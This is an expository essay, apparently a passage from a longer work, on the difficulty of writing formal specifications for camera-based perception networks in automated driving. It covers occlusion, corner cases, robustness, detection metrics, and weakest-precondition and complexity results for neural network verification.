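Suppose a child is standing behind a parked van, completely hidden from the camera. The camera records the same image as it would if the pavement behind the van were empty. A formula over pixels has one truth value per image, so a formula meant to be true exactly when a child is present is wrong about one of the two scenes. No network or human could do better from this image.

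Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, describe the sensor as a function from the real scene to the recorded data. They set aside cases in which the data lack the necessary context, and say that a system must infer it from earlier moments or prior knowledge, such as the rule to drive slowly near parked cars because children may appear.

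Distance can be ambiguous as well. A child 1.2 metres tall at 25 metres and an adult 1.8 metres tall at 37.5 metres have the same height in the image. In the brake example, the requirement applies to the child but not to the adult. Other clues, such as where the feet meet the road, usually resolve the ambiguity, but this one can mislead if the road slopes.

Unlike the argument about detectors, this one proves its conclusion, that the ground truth is not a function of the pixels. However, it only applies to images that fit more than one relevant scene, so it does not explain why nobody can write the formula for a pedestrian in full view on a clear day. Engineers can also avoid some of the problem by choosing a different requirement. If perception only has to report pedestrians that the image shows, the controller has to account for the hidden child, which it can do by slowing down near parked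 vans. Requiring a report whenever some scene that fits the image contains a pedestrian would make perception report one behind every van. More sensors and earlier frames rule out some of the possible scenes, but a child who was behind the van before the car arrived is not in any frame.

### The road produces cases that nobody listed

Automated cars operate in an open context, an environment whose possible contents nobody can list in advance. Schmidt and colleagues describe the variety of road scenarios as endless and conclude that collecting difficult cases one by one does not scale. They also find the existing collections inconsistent. For example, one classifies a traffic jam as an anomaly, although existing systems from BMW and Daimler work only in traffic jams. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which the camera of a partially automated car did not distinguish a white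 truck from a bright sky, a combination they say a human test designer would hardly have thought of.

An endless supply of cases rules out a complete list, but a formula can instead state a general rule. "The number is even" correctly sorts numbers that nobody has ever written down. For pedestrians, no such rule is known. In an open context, an engineer who builds an approximate formula from known cases also cannot tell how many are missing. The world also changes after the formula is finished, as it did when electric scooters appeared.

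Restricting the operational design domain reduces the variety of inputs. But a restriction such as "on a motorway, by day, in dry weather" describes the scene, so an engineer who wants to include it in the network's precondition still has to express it in pixels.

Schmidt and colleagues instead propose defining a corner case as an image and label whose probability is close to zero under the distribution of the training data. The image may contain an unknown object in a familiar scene, or the whole image may look different, for example because of fog. Such images stop being corner cases once developers add enough of them to the training data. This definition needs neither a list nor a description of a pedestrian. However, it only describes how familiar an image is, and a network can still miss a pedestrian in a familiar image.

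### Collision avoidance with five inputs

The difficulty comes from what the inputs mean, not from using a neural network. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, illustrates this. Researchers have built a version with neural networks that each take five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both. Each network scores five recommendations, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a sharp turn, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

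An engineer can write a requirement for such a network in one line. One published property is roughly that if the distance and the drone's speed are above set limits and the other aircraft's speed is below another, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value. Every term is a physical quantity, as in the brake program. Guy Katz and colleagues proved several such properties in 2017 with a tool written for neural networks.

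The ACAS Xu networks are also far smaller than an object detector. Their size made the proofs feasible, but the one-line requirement would be just as easy to write for a network with a billion weights and the same five inputs.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues stress that ACAS Xu bypasses perception, because the aircraft's sensors and radio communication supply the other aircraft's position. The proofs therefore take the reported distance as given, just as the calculation for the brake program takes d as given.

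### Cheng and colleagues' learned characterizer

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried to prove a property of a network that Audi had developed as a standby system. The network takes camera images and computes the next point the car should drive to and the car's orientation there, without first listing objects. A typical requirement is that the network must never suggest steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right.

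The difficulties, according to Cheng and colleagues, are that the network is very large and that it is "practically impossible" to express "the road strongly bends to the right" as constraints on the input values. Without such a condition, the analysis allows every possible setting of the pixels and always finds violations, but experts reject the offending images because they are so unlike anything on a road. Some, for example, have no texture at all.

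Their solution is to learn the condition from examples. People label images by whether the road bends right, and a small additional network, the *input property characterizer*, learns to reproduce the labels. It takes as input the neuron values from one of the last layers of the Audi network rather than the image itself, so both networks share everything up to that layer.

1. The verification program ignores all the earlier layers and treats the values at the shared layer as free variables.
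2. It searches for values at which the characterizer answers "bends to the right" and the remaining layers produce the forbidden steering output.
3. If there are none, no image can lead to this combination, because every image produces some set of values at the shared layer.

This reduces computation considerably, but the free variables can take values that no real image would produce. Cheng and colleagues therefore restrict the search to a region they derive from the training data. They record the smallest and largest value of each neuron, and in some cases also the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. The proof holds only inside this region, so a monitor in the car has to check the neurons' values for every image and warn if they fall outside it.

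Cheng and colleagues used data from a section of the German A9 motorway to prove, in this conditional sense, that the network cannot suggest steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead in the same situation, and they suspect a limitation of the network. A failed proof of this type does not show that a real image would cause the error, because the values that violate the property may not correspond to any image.

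The characterizer failed for some conditions. When Cheng and colleagues trained one to recognise road users in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. Their explanation is that a network which reduces an image to a few output numbers discards unrelated information before the last layers. A characterizer attached to an earlier layer might find this information, but the verification program would have to analyse more of the network. The discarded information may be what matters for safety, for example if the car should take a vehicle in the next lane into account and does not.

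Even a good characterizer sometimes reports a bend that isn't there, in which case the proof merely covers more images than necessary. When it misses a real bend, however, the proof does not cover that image. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of a missed case γ and conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network's output is safe for all the images used to train the characterizer. Suppose one image in ten shows a bend to the right, and the characterizer misses 2 per cent of these. Then γ is 0.002, and the proof leaves out one image in 500. At ten frames a second, that is one frame every 50 seconds on average, although the steering output may well be correct in these frames too.

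A small γ can be misleading for rare conditions, because it is a share of all images, not just those that satisfy the condition. If one motorway image in 100,000 shows a pedestrian, a characterizer that always answers "no pedestrian" has a γ of at most 0.00001. The guarantee would hold with a probability of 99.999 per cent but cover no images with pedestrians. A safety engineer would need to know what share of the pedestrian images the characterizer misses.

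### Local robustness

Most research on verifying neural networks avoids stating the input condition by starting from an image that someone has already labelled. A network is locally robust at an image x₀ if its output stays the same for every image within a small distance ε of x₀. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that finding a suitable formalisation is one of the biggest challenges in verifying AI systems, then treats the search for a violation of robustness as an ordinary verification problem.

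The formula for this condition is simple and does not need a definition of a pedestrian. Each of the 6.2 million values must differ from the corresponding value in x₀ by at most ε. If ε is 2, each value has up to five permitted settings, so the condition allows up to about 10 to the power 4.3 million images, more than any test could cover.

These images are still only a minute part of all possible images, and they all look almost identical. If the pedestrian moves half a step to the left, many pixel values at the edge of her body change by much more than 2, and the new image is outside the set. In lecture slides on the subject, Seshia asks whether the small changes occur in practice, and what happens when large pixel changes leave the image's meaning the same. He also asks how much a misleading input affects the system that contains the network.

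A detector can be robust around x₀ and still be wrong, for example if it misses the pedestrian in x₀ and in all the neighbouring images. An engineer can also require the output for x₀ to be correct, but this needs a human label and covers only labelled images and their neighbours.

Global robustness requires a network to give the same output for any two images within ε of each other. Girard-Satabin and colleagues call this property intractable to verify. It is also undesirable if it covers every possible setting of the pixels. Any image can be changed into any other in steps no larger than ε, and the output must stay the same at each step, so only a network that gives the same answer for every image satisfies the property.

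### Conditions on the scene instead of the image

Another approach states the condition in terms of objects in the world instead of pixels. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) specifies that, for every pedestrian within a given range, the object detector of an automated parking system must output a pedestrian at almost the same position. The paper also gives a version for image sequences, in which the detector may miss an object in at most one of a stated number of frames.

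This is a proper logical formula that doesn't require describing a pedestrian in pixels, because the predicate "pedestrian(y)" is true whenever y is a pedestrian. Like the controller's requirement on r, the formula is useful for tests in known scenes, but a verification program can't use it to determine which images to consider.

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveys the types of specification available for neural networks. According to Mozumder and colleagues, it calls for requirements over a *semantic feature space*, whose variables are things like the position of a car or the colour of a traffic light. In Seshia's slides, a renderer, a program that produces images, turns each combination of features into pixels, which the network then processes. The engineer writes the condition on the features rather than on the pixels.

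CAMUS, whose name stands for "Certifying Autonomous deep Models Using Simulators", applies this idea to the simulators that car makers already use for training and testing. Let s be a setting of the simulator's parameters, such as the number and positions of pedestrians and the weather. The simulator g turns s into an image g(s), from which the perception network p computes an estimate of the parameters. The requirement is

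for every s, the distance between s and p(g(s)) is at most ε.

An automated proof would cover every image the simulator can generate, including those nobody has generated. Girard-Satabin and colleagues admit that an engineer would have to translate the simulator into logical formulas, which they leave to future work. The result would be useful on a road only if the simulator's images were realistic and varied enough.

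In the paper's simple example, the images are black and white, each obstacle is a single white pixel, and the network must give an alarm if there is an obstacle in the lower half. As the paper remarks, an obstacle has an exact definition here, so the pixel formula is trivial: at least one pixel in the lower half is white. The abstract announces a formal proof for this example, but the paper defers the experimental results to a later version.

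Two settings of the simulator can also produce the same image, in which case the network gives the same estimate for both. The network can meet the requirement for both only if that estimate is within ε of each setting, so the settings can differ by at most 2ε. A scene with a pedestrian completely hidden behind a van produces the same image as the scene without her, but the number of pedestrians is different. If ε is small enough to distinguish one pedestrian from none, no network can satisfy the requirement for both scenes. The engineer therefore has to exclude hidden pedestrians from the requirement, which means deciding how much of a person must be visible for it to apply.

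### Partial specifications

A specification can be useful without covering every input. A *partial specification* states what the network must do in some situations and leaves the others open, much like the simpler condition Dijkstra uses in place of a long weakest precondition.

Some partial specifications are easy to write in pixels. For example, if an engineer mirrors an image, a pedestrian detector should return the mirrored boxes. Mirroring only swaps pixel values between the left and right halves of the image, so the formula for this requirement does not mention pedestrians. But a detector that never returns a box meets the requirement for every image, so the specification needs other requirements too.

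Requirements that come from traffic rules are more specific. From a Virginia law that forbids following another vehicle too closely, Mozumder and colleagues derive the requirement that a driving network must not accelerate when a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. They deliberately made the requirement weaker than the law, with a shorter distance than the law implies and no obligation to brake, so any violation of it should also violate the law.

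This works at normal speeds but not in slow traffic. By the two-second rule that Mozumder and colleagues mention, 10 metres is enough at any speed up to 5 metres per second (18 km/h). A car moving off in a queue may have to accelerate with another vehicle a few metres ahead. An accurate requirement would also need to include the car's speed, which a single image does not contain.

"In the same lane" also describes the scene rather than the pixels. Mozumder and colleagues connect such conditions to images by learning from labelled data. Their driving example uses 10,885 simulated images, each with a *scene graph*, a diagram that links objects such as cars and lanes by relations such as "in" or "left of". If the graph shows that the car with the camera is in one lane, that a second lane is to the left of the first, and that another car is in the second lane, a program can derive the phrase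 "a car is in the lane to the left". The program selects the images that satisfy the requirement's condition, and the researchers use these to adapt an image generator. The generator then produces new images from the wording of the condition, and a simple check tests whether the network's output for each image is acceptable.

They tried this with 23 requirements on four datasets, including one of handwritten digits and one of faces, and report that the generated tests were realistic and revealed faults. A general-purpose image generator without the adaptation was less suitable because, given only the wording of the condition, it produced some images with cars driving in the opposite direction and others with a different camera perspective. The method finds faults but does not prove that there are none, and a reported fault may be spurious if the generated image does not satisfy the condition.

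### Specifications that contain another network

Xie and colleagues accept that they cannot define a stop sign and let a second network decide instead. If f is the driving network and g is a *specification network* trained only to recognise stop signs, the requirement becomes

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

This is a formula over pixels, though a long one, because it includes all the weights of g. A verification program can analyse both networks together and search for an image on which they conflict. Cheng and colleagues' characterizer is similar, but it takes its input from a late layer of the network being verified, while g processes the image independently.

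Xie and colleagues tested the idea on very small networks. They reduced photographs of German traffic signs to 16 by 16 values. Both networks had three hidden layers, with 12 neurons per layer in the network under examination and 5 in the specification network. For ten types of sign, the program proved that whenever the specification network recognises the sign, the other network does too. The researchers suspect the low resolution made this possible. For handwritten digits, the program found a counterexample in every case but one, when it ran out of time.

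They also used a specification network to exclude meaningless images. It was an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its input and usually does so poorly for images unlike its training data. One requirement was that the network being verified must be confident in its answer. Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples to this requirement often looked like random noise. When the requirement applied only to images the autoencoder could reproduce well, the counterexamples resembled digits.

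Such a proof shows that two networks agree. If g misses a stop sign that is partly covered by snow, f may drive on without violating the requirement. If g never output "yes", any f would satisfy the requirement. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid shared errors. They suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV might one day supply specification networks. This would settle who is responsible for g, but proving g correct would still require a specification for g.

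More recent proposals replace the specially trained network with general models or with learned scene graphs. *NeuroStrata* (2025) presents a system in which an engineer describes a traffic scene in ordinary language and then formalises it in temporal logic, which can express that something happens eventually. A neural network extracts a scene graph from the video, and a second component computes how well the graph matches the formula. Developers can use the mismatch to train the network. The formula is easy to read, but whether it is true of a given video depends on the network that extracts the graph.

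Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, use a vision-language model, which learns from captioned images to place images and text in a common numerical space. In their example, an experimental NASA rover must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. A language model first helps turn this requirement into a formula with two conditions, "on path" and "cone encounter". The program then counts a condition as true of an image if the computed similarity between the image and a short caption is above 0.4. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues, 2025) also proposes specifying behaviour with the numerical representations of pretrained models.

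An engineer can write such a condition in a few words, without training a new recogniser for each object. Mavridou and colleagues present their work as an idea paper and note that vision-language models still struggle with complex spatial relationships. Many traffic requirements depend on these relationships, such as whether a pedestrian is in front of the car or beside it. The same image may count as an encounter with a cone at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.5, so the threshold is part of the definition of a cone. To choose it sensibly, an engineer needs images that people have already labelled.

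## What counts as a correct detection

Even when people have labelled what each image shows, the engineer still has to decide which outputs to accept. A box on the wrong side of the street would satisfy the postcondition "the output contains a pedestrian box". To write a usable postcondition, the engineer has to answer at least five questions.

- Up to what distance does the requirement apply? Si, Krini and colleagues (2022), in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, suggest evaluating detectors on objects 10 to 20 metres and 30 to 50 metres away. They give braking distances of 10 metres from 30 km/h and 29 metres from 50 km/h.
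- How much of the person must be visible? A requirement for fully visible pedestrians does not apply to a child stepping out from behind a van until the whole child is in view.
- How far may the box be from the person's true position, and in which direction?
- May the detector return two boxes for one person, or one box for two people? A controller that avoids every box can cope with both, until the two people walk off in different directions.
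- How many frames may the detector miss?

To handle missed frames, Si and colleagues consider a vote in which the system accepts a pedestrian whom the detector finds in at least two of three frames. If the detector is right 90.2 per cent of the time, the vote is right 97.3 per cent of the time. This assumes that errors in the three frames are independent, but frames a tenth of a second apart look almost the same, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame is likely to miss them in the next. If the errors always coincide, the vote is right only 90.2 per cent of the time.

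### Overlap and coverage

Benchmarks often judge position by an IoU threshold. Suppose the label for a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A box of 36 by 100 pixels inside the label has an IoU of 3,600 / 4,000, or 0.90. A box of 60 by 120 pixels around the label has an IoU of 4,000 / 7,200, or 0.56. With a threshold of 0.7, the benchmark would accept the small box and reject the large one. But the large box covers the whole person, while the small one misses a strip about 7 centimetres wide, assuming the person is 1.8 metres tall.

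IoU also does not reflect which part of the person the box misses. A box of 40 by 90 pixels inside the label scores 0.90 whether it cuts off the top of the head or the feet. Many systems estimate distance from the bottom edge of the box, where the feet meet the road. With a level camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, cutting 10 pixels off the bottom makes a person 27 metres away appear to be 30.7 metres away. The braking controller described earlier would then fail to brake when it had to.

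Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, use coverage as the safety criterion instead. They call a detection safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled box. A car that stays outside the predicted box cannot hit a person inside it. But a planner without a safety margin may treat everything outside the box as free space, so the car could hit an arm that the box does not cover. They consider only unoccluded pedestrians within "a certain distance", which they do not specify.

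A box around the entire image would satisfy this criterion for every pedestrian but leave the car no free space to drive into. Coverage therefore needs a second requirement that limits false alarms and oversized boxes. Coverage also doesn't determine distance, since a large box far away can cover the same part of the image as a smaller one nearby. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter criterion for detectors that return three-dimensional boxes. The predicted box must enclose the object as seen from the car, and its near side must not be farther away than the object's. The paper scores the first condition by the share of the labelled area that the prediction covers. In the example above, this gives 0.90 for the small box and 1 for the large one, the reverse of their ranking by IoU.

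### A proof about enlarged boxes

Cheng and colleagues achieve coverage without retraining the detector by adding ordinary code that enlarges every predicted box. To set the enlargement, they measure how much wider and taller each predicted box in the training images would have to be to contain its label. In an example with three boxes, the width factors are 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0, and the height factors are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. The code uses the largest of each, so it makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as tall.

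The enlargement multiplies the area of each box by 2.28. Enlarging a perfect box would lower its IoU with the label from 1 to 0.44, and a benchmark with a threshold of 0.5 would count it as an error. The enlargement cannot help a pedestrian for whom the detector returns no box.

Cheng and colleagues then tried to prove that the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrians in the ODD. They started from two claims:

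1. Whatever is true of the detector's behaviour on all training images is also true in the ODD.
2. On all training images, the enlarged boxes cover the labels.

They translated the claims into logical formulas for PVS, a program that checks proofs, and found that the conclusion did not follow, because the second claim is about labels and the conclusion is about people. The proof succeeded only after they added the assumption that every label in the training data encloses the pedestrian, and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

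The missing assumption also affects methods that calculate confidence in a conclusion from engineers' confidence in the individual claims. If engineers are fully confident in the two original claims, such a method could assign full confidence to a conclusion that does not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues therefore regard the calculated confidence as at most an upper bound.

The argument depends mainly on the first claim, because the enlargement factors were chosen to make the second one true. Cheng and colleagues call their version of the first claim "extremely strong" and use it to keep the example easy to understand. Taken literally, it is stronger than any real dataset could justify, because it applies to every property that compares the detector's output with any function of the image. One such function returns one box for all training images and a different box for all other images.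 The property "this function returns the first box" is true of every training image, so by the first claim it is true of every image in the ODD. The training data would then have to contain every image the car will ever record.

An engineer could claim only that if the enlarged boxes cover all pedestrians in the training images, they also cover all pedestrians on the road. That claim is enough for the proof, but whether it is true is what the engineer wanted to find out. Cheng and colleagues leave replacing it with something measurable to future work.

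The assumption about labels can also fail. If an annotator draws a label 38 pixels wide around a person who is 40 pixels wide, a predicted box can contain the label and still miss part of the person. If the annotator overlooks someone, a failure to detect that person goes unrecorded, and a correct box counts as a false alarm. *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving* (Mori, 2024) describes a concrete barrier that appeared to move in nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded street scenes, because its annotated position shifted between frames. Mori also notes that annotators who rely only on the car's own sensors cannot label objects hidden from those sensors.

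### Requirements from driving needs

Mori's doctoral thesis derives requirements for detectors without assuming a particular planner. It first determines which objects are relevant. An object is relevant if the car might have to take it into account to avoid a collision or obey traffic law, given cautious assumptions about what the car and the object might do next. Mori worked out formulas for basic traffic situations, such as following, crossing and merging, using a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a braking deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. The formulas need only the positions and movements of the objects, not a map or knowledge of anyone's intentions.

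On nuScenes, these relevance criteria classified only 10 per cent of the moving objects as irrelevant, and some objects more than 100 metres away as relevant. They also count hidden objects, because an object can be dangerous even if the car's sensors cannot detect it. They are a better description of what the car needs to know than Cheng and colleagues' criterion, but no camera-based detector can satisfy them for someone who is completely hidden.

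The second step determines how accurate the output must be. Traffic rules and safety standards contain no suitable figures, so Mori took figures from experiments on human perception. People typically misjudge distances by at least 15 per cent, so a detector may underestimate a distance by up to 15 per cent. It may never overestimate one, since that could cause an accident. For a pedestrian 20 metres away, any reported distance from 17 to 20 metres is acceptable. The direction to the object may be wrong by up to 5 degrees, again only on the cautious side. The detector has 150 milliseconds to report a new object and must then detect it in every frame. The braking controller described earlier could tolerate an overestimate of a few metres, but a requirement meant for any planner cannot rely on that tolerance.

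Mori handles duplicates by pairing each detection with at most one object. A second box for the same pedestrian is left unpaired, so it counts as a false alarm even if both boxes are accurate.

Mori tested three published detectors, two that use laser scans and one that uses camera images. For each measured quantity, about half of the estimates were on the forbidden side, so almost every object had at least one failure. One would expect this when training treats errors in both directions alike. Even when Mori ignored the direction of the errors, the detectors had between 0.72 and 0.82 collision-relevant failures per object. This figure includes missed objects and false alarms, and one object can have several failures, so it is not the share of objects that the detectors got wrong.

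These results show that the detectors do not meet the requirements, but not that the thresholds are correct. To check the thresholds, Mori added errors to the input of a network that predicts how road users will move, and measured whether its predictions got worse. The results supported a tolerance for distance errors that grows with distance, but did not confirm the ban on overestimates or the 5-degree limit. Mori suggests that the test did not confirm the ban because it measured how far the predictions deviated, not whether the deviations were dangerous. Mori could not test the 150-millisecond limit because nuScenes has labels only every 500 milliseconds.

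### Requirements from human performance

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) also use people as the standard, but they measure what people can recognise in altered images. They hold that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either. Such changes can be far larger than the tiny ones considered in local robustness.

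Hu and colleagues chose eight types of change, including frost, blur, brightness and noise, and measured the strength of each change with a score from 0 to 1 based on models of human vision. About 2,000 participants saw original and altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. For each type of change, the researchers looked for the score at which people's performance dropped significantly.

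For frost on ordinary photographs, that score was 0.84. The resulting requirement is that the network be at least as accurate on images with frost up to 0.84 as on the originals. A second requirement compares the network's answers before and after the change, without using labels, and its limit for frost is 0.91. An engineer can check both automatically with a sample of images.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, though some fell only slightly short. Frost reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, from 99.57 to 99.07 per cent, which more than doubled its errors, from about 4 to 9 in 1,000 images. The networks only had to decide whether an image showed a car, so the tests did not measure how well a detector would locate pedestrians. Hu and colleagues expect the method to work for object detection but had not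 tried it.

Their requirements apply to averages, so a network can meet them despite making mistakes. A poor network can also meet them, just as it can satisfy local robustness. In one of their examples, a network meets the accuracy requirement by correctly classifying one in three original images and one in three altered images.

### Metrics that give more weight to dangerous errors

Other researchers have built safety into the scores that developers use to compare detectors. An early example is *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, which Mori cites as a 2020 publication by Volk and colleagues. It identifies zones where a collision is possible, penalises missed objects there, and accounts for how long the detector takes to find an object. *EPSM* (2025) combines the danger from object detection errors with the danger from lane detection errors. Both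 papers state that a good score does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

In an earlier study, Liao and colleagues compared detectors' scores with collision rates in a driving simulator and found some evidence that the two are related. The correlation had an absolute value of 0.699 for mean average precision, the usual benchmark score, and 0.925 for a score that includes their coverage criterion. This suggests that the new score is better for choosing between detectors, but the study does not provide a value above which a detector is safe. Mori considers a requirement complete only if it has both a metric and such a threshold.

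Their second metric is a variant of IoU that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearer the car. For a vehicle 4 metres long whose centre is 10 metres ahead, one version gives the near end a weight of 1.56 and the far end a weight of 0.69. Liao and colleagues added this metric to the training of SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and plans the car's path. In tests on nuScenes, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, but the standard detection score also fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5.

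### Requirements that must hold for every image

A criterion such as coverage determines whether a single output is acceptable. To use it in the same way as the brake program's requirement, an engineer must also specify the inputs for which the output must be acceptable. One possible requirement is "for every image in the ODD that shows a fully visible pedestrian within 30 metres, a predicted box covers the pedestrian".

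If a requirement demands an acceptable output for every image in a set, a single missed pedestrian in that set shows that the detector does not meet it. Liao and colleagues write that the statistical nature of deep learning inevitably leads to some wrong predictions, and anyone who has tested a detector usually has examples. The weakest precondition for an acceptable output still exists, but it excludes some images that the requirement covers. Combining detectors reduces errors without eliminating them. Mori constructed a hypothetical combination that is right whenever any one of its detectors is right, and even this made errors.

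The requirement also fails to distinguish good detectors from bad ones. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 fails it, just as one that misses one in three does. If errors are independent, the better detector has a 90 per cent chance of getting through a test of 1,000 pedestrian images without a miss. But at ten frames a second, an hour with a pedestrian in view produces 36,000 images, and the detector would miss the pedestrian in three or four of them on average.

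An engineer can try to weaken the requirement until the detector meets it. One way is to exclude difficult images, so that the requirement covers only upright pedestrians within 15 metres, in daylight and against a plain background. The detector may have no known failures under these conditions, but the car will still encounter pedestrians outside them. At the limit of this approach, the detector is required to find only the pedestrians it already finds, which is true of any detector.

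Another way to miss fewer people is to lower the detector's confidence threshold, say from 0.5 to 0.01, but the detector may then return boxes all over the image. The car would keep braking when nothing is in the way, or its developers would have to make the controller ignore most of the boxes, including some around real pedestrians.

The engineer can also allow missed frames. If the detector has to find a pedestrian in only one of every ten frames, it may miss nine in a row. At ten frames per second, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 13.5 metres in that time. A controller that starts braking early enough could tolerate this, so the weaker requirement may still be useful. But the detector may miss some pedestrians in every frame, perhaps because of an unusual posture or costume, and one such case makes even the weaker requirement false.

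The remaining option is to allow a certain rate of failures, as in safety cases. A detector that sometimes errs can meet this requirement, but meeting it no longer guarantees a correct output for any particular image.

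## Computing preconditions from a trained network

A trained detector has a weakest precondition for any postcondition an engineer chooses, even an imperfect one. The detector is a fixed program of assignments and conditionals, and its few loops, such as the one that removes duplicate boxes, run a limited number of times. Dijkstra's rules therefore apply to the whole program and give the preimage of the postcondition.

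### A network with two units

This network has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

```
h1 := max(0, x1 - x2)
h2 := max(0, x2 - x1)
y  := h1 + h2
```

If x1 and x2 are the brightness values of two neighbouring pixels, y is the contrast between them. Let the postcondition be y ≥ 1, which means there is a visible edge between the pixels.

The last assignment turns the postcondition into h1 + h2 ≥ 1. Each "max" is a conditional. The unit is *on* if its sum is positive and *off* otherwise. Two units have four combinations:

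- Both on: this requires x1 > x2 and x2 > x1, which is impossible.
- h1 on and h2 off: y equals x1 − x2, so the condition is x1 − x2 ≥ 1.
- h1 off and h2 on: y equals x2 − x1, so the condition is x2 − x1 ≥ 1.
- Both off: x1 equals x2, so y is 0 and the postcondition is false.

The weakest precondition is therefore "x1 − x2 ≥ 1 or x2 − x1 ≥ 1". On a graph of x1 against x2, it consists of two regions separated by a strip of low contrast. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy it, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), does not, so no single list of linear inequalities can describe the set, although two lists can.

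### From two units to millions

An engineer could also stop after substituting the first two lines into the third, because the formula "max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1) ≥ 1" is already a correct weakest precondition. The same substitution is easy for an object detector, but it gives a formula about as long as the detector itself. Testing one image against this formula amounts to running the detector. The difficulty is in checking whether every image in some large set satisfies the formula, or in finding a description short enough to compare with a requirement.

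The case distinction used above gives such a description for a small network. For each pattern of units that are on and off, the network's output is a linear function of its input, and a list of linear inequalities describes the acceptable inputs. But n units have up to 2^n patterns, or about 1.3 × 10^30 for 100 units.

Many of these patterns cannot occur, like the one with both units on. If 100 units in a single layer receive the same two inputs, each switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. A hundred lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 pieces, so at most 5,051 patterns cover the whole plane apart from the lines. But this limit rises steeply with the number of inputs, and a layer with at least as many inputs as units can produce every pattern. A camera image has millions of inputs, so geometry rules out very few patterns. Real photographs might produce only a small share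 of the patterns, but to use that in a proof, an engineer would need a formal description of real photographs.

### The complexity result of 2017

Guy Katz and colleagues, who verified the collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu, also proved that the basic yes-or-no question is NP-complete. Given a ReLU network and a list of linear inequalities on its inputs and outputs, the question is whether some input and the network's output for it satisfy all the inequalities.

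A problem is NP-complete if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution and if every other problem with that property can be translated into it. In their proof, Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true. Each clause has the form "a or b or c", where any of the three may be negated.

The two-unit network shows how such a translation can work. If x lies between 0 and 1 and the inputs are x1 = x and x2 = 1 − x, then y is the absolute value of 2x − 1. This equals 1 only if x is 0 or 1, so the condition y ≥ 1 restricts x to two values, which can stand for false and true. One more unit can represent a clause, because 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if none is. A network built from these parts has a suitable input exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

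The theorem implies that no algorithm can answer every such question in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is a worst-case result and does not imply that the question is hard for a particular detector, since training may never produce anything resembling a difficult logic puzzle. It also does not rule out a tool that finds an approximate answer quickly.

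*ROSAR* (2024), which presents a method for retraining detectors that find objects in sonar images, draws the stronger conclusion that, because verification is NP-complete, analysing networks as large as the detector YOLOX is infeasible in most cases with limited resources. That may well be true, but the evidence has to come from the running times of actual tools, because the NP-completeness theorem also applies to the ACAS Xu networks, for which Katz and colleagues completed their proofs.

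Computing the whole precondition is harder than finding one input. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) attribute the limited scale of provable methods to the problem being #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a puzzle like 3-SAT, where even finding one can take very long.

### DeepInfer's approximate inverse

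One way to avoid the many cases is to treat each layer as if it had an inverse, as the tool DeepInfer does. Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), who present it in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, are among the few to explicitly apply Dijkstra's weakest-precondition calculus to trained networks.

DeepInfer starts from a postcondition on the output, which in the experiments was that the output is at least 0.95, and works backwards one layer at a time. A layer generally has no exact inverse, because many inputs produce the same output. Ahmed and colleagues therefore use a least-squares solution and derive a rule for each common type of non-linear function. The result is one range for each input of the network. The method requires a similar amount of computation to one training step, and the tool took less than four seconds for each model.

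This method is fast, but its result is not a weakest precondition in Dijkstra's sense. For example, a layer might compute only x1 − x2, with the postcondition that the result is at least 1. The smallest pair of inputs with a difference of 1 is (0.5, −0.5), so a least-squares inverse turns the postcondition into "x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ −0.5". This condition is not sufficient, because the inputs (0.5, 5) satisfy it but give −4.5. It is also not necessary, because the inputs (0, −2) violate it but give 2, which meets the postcondition.

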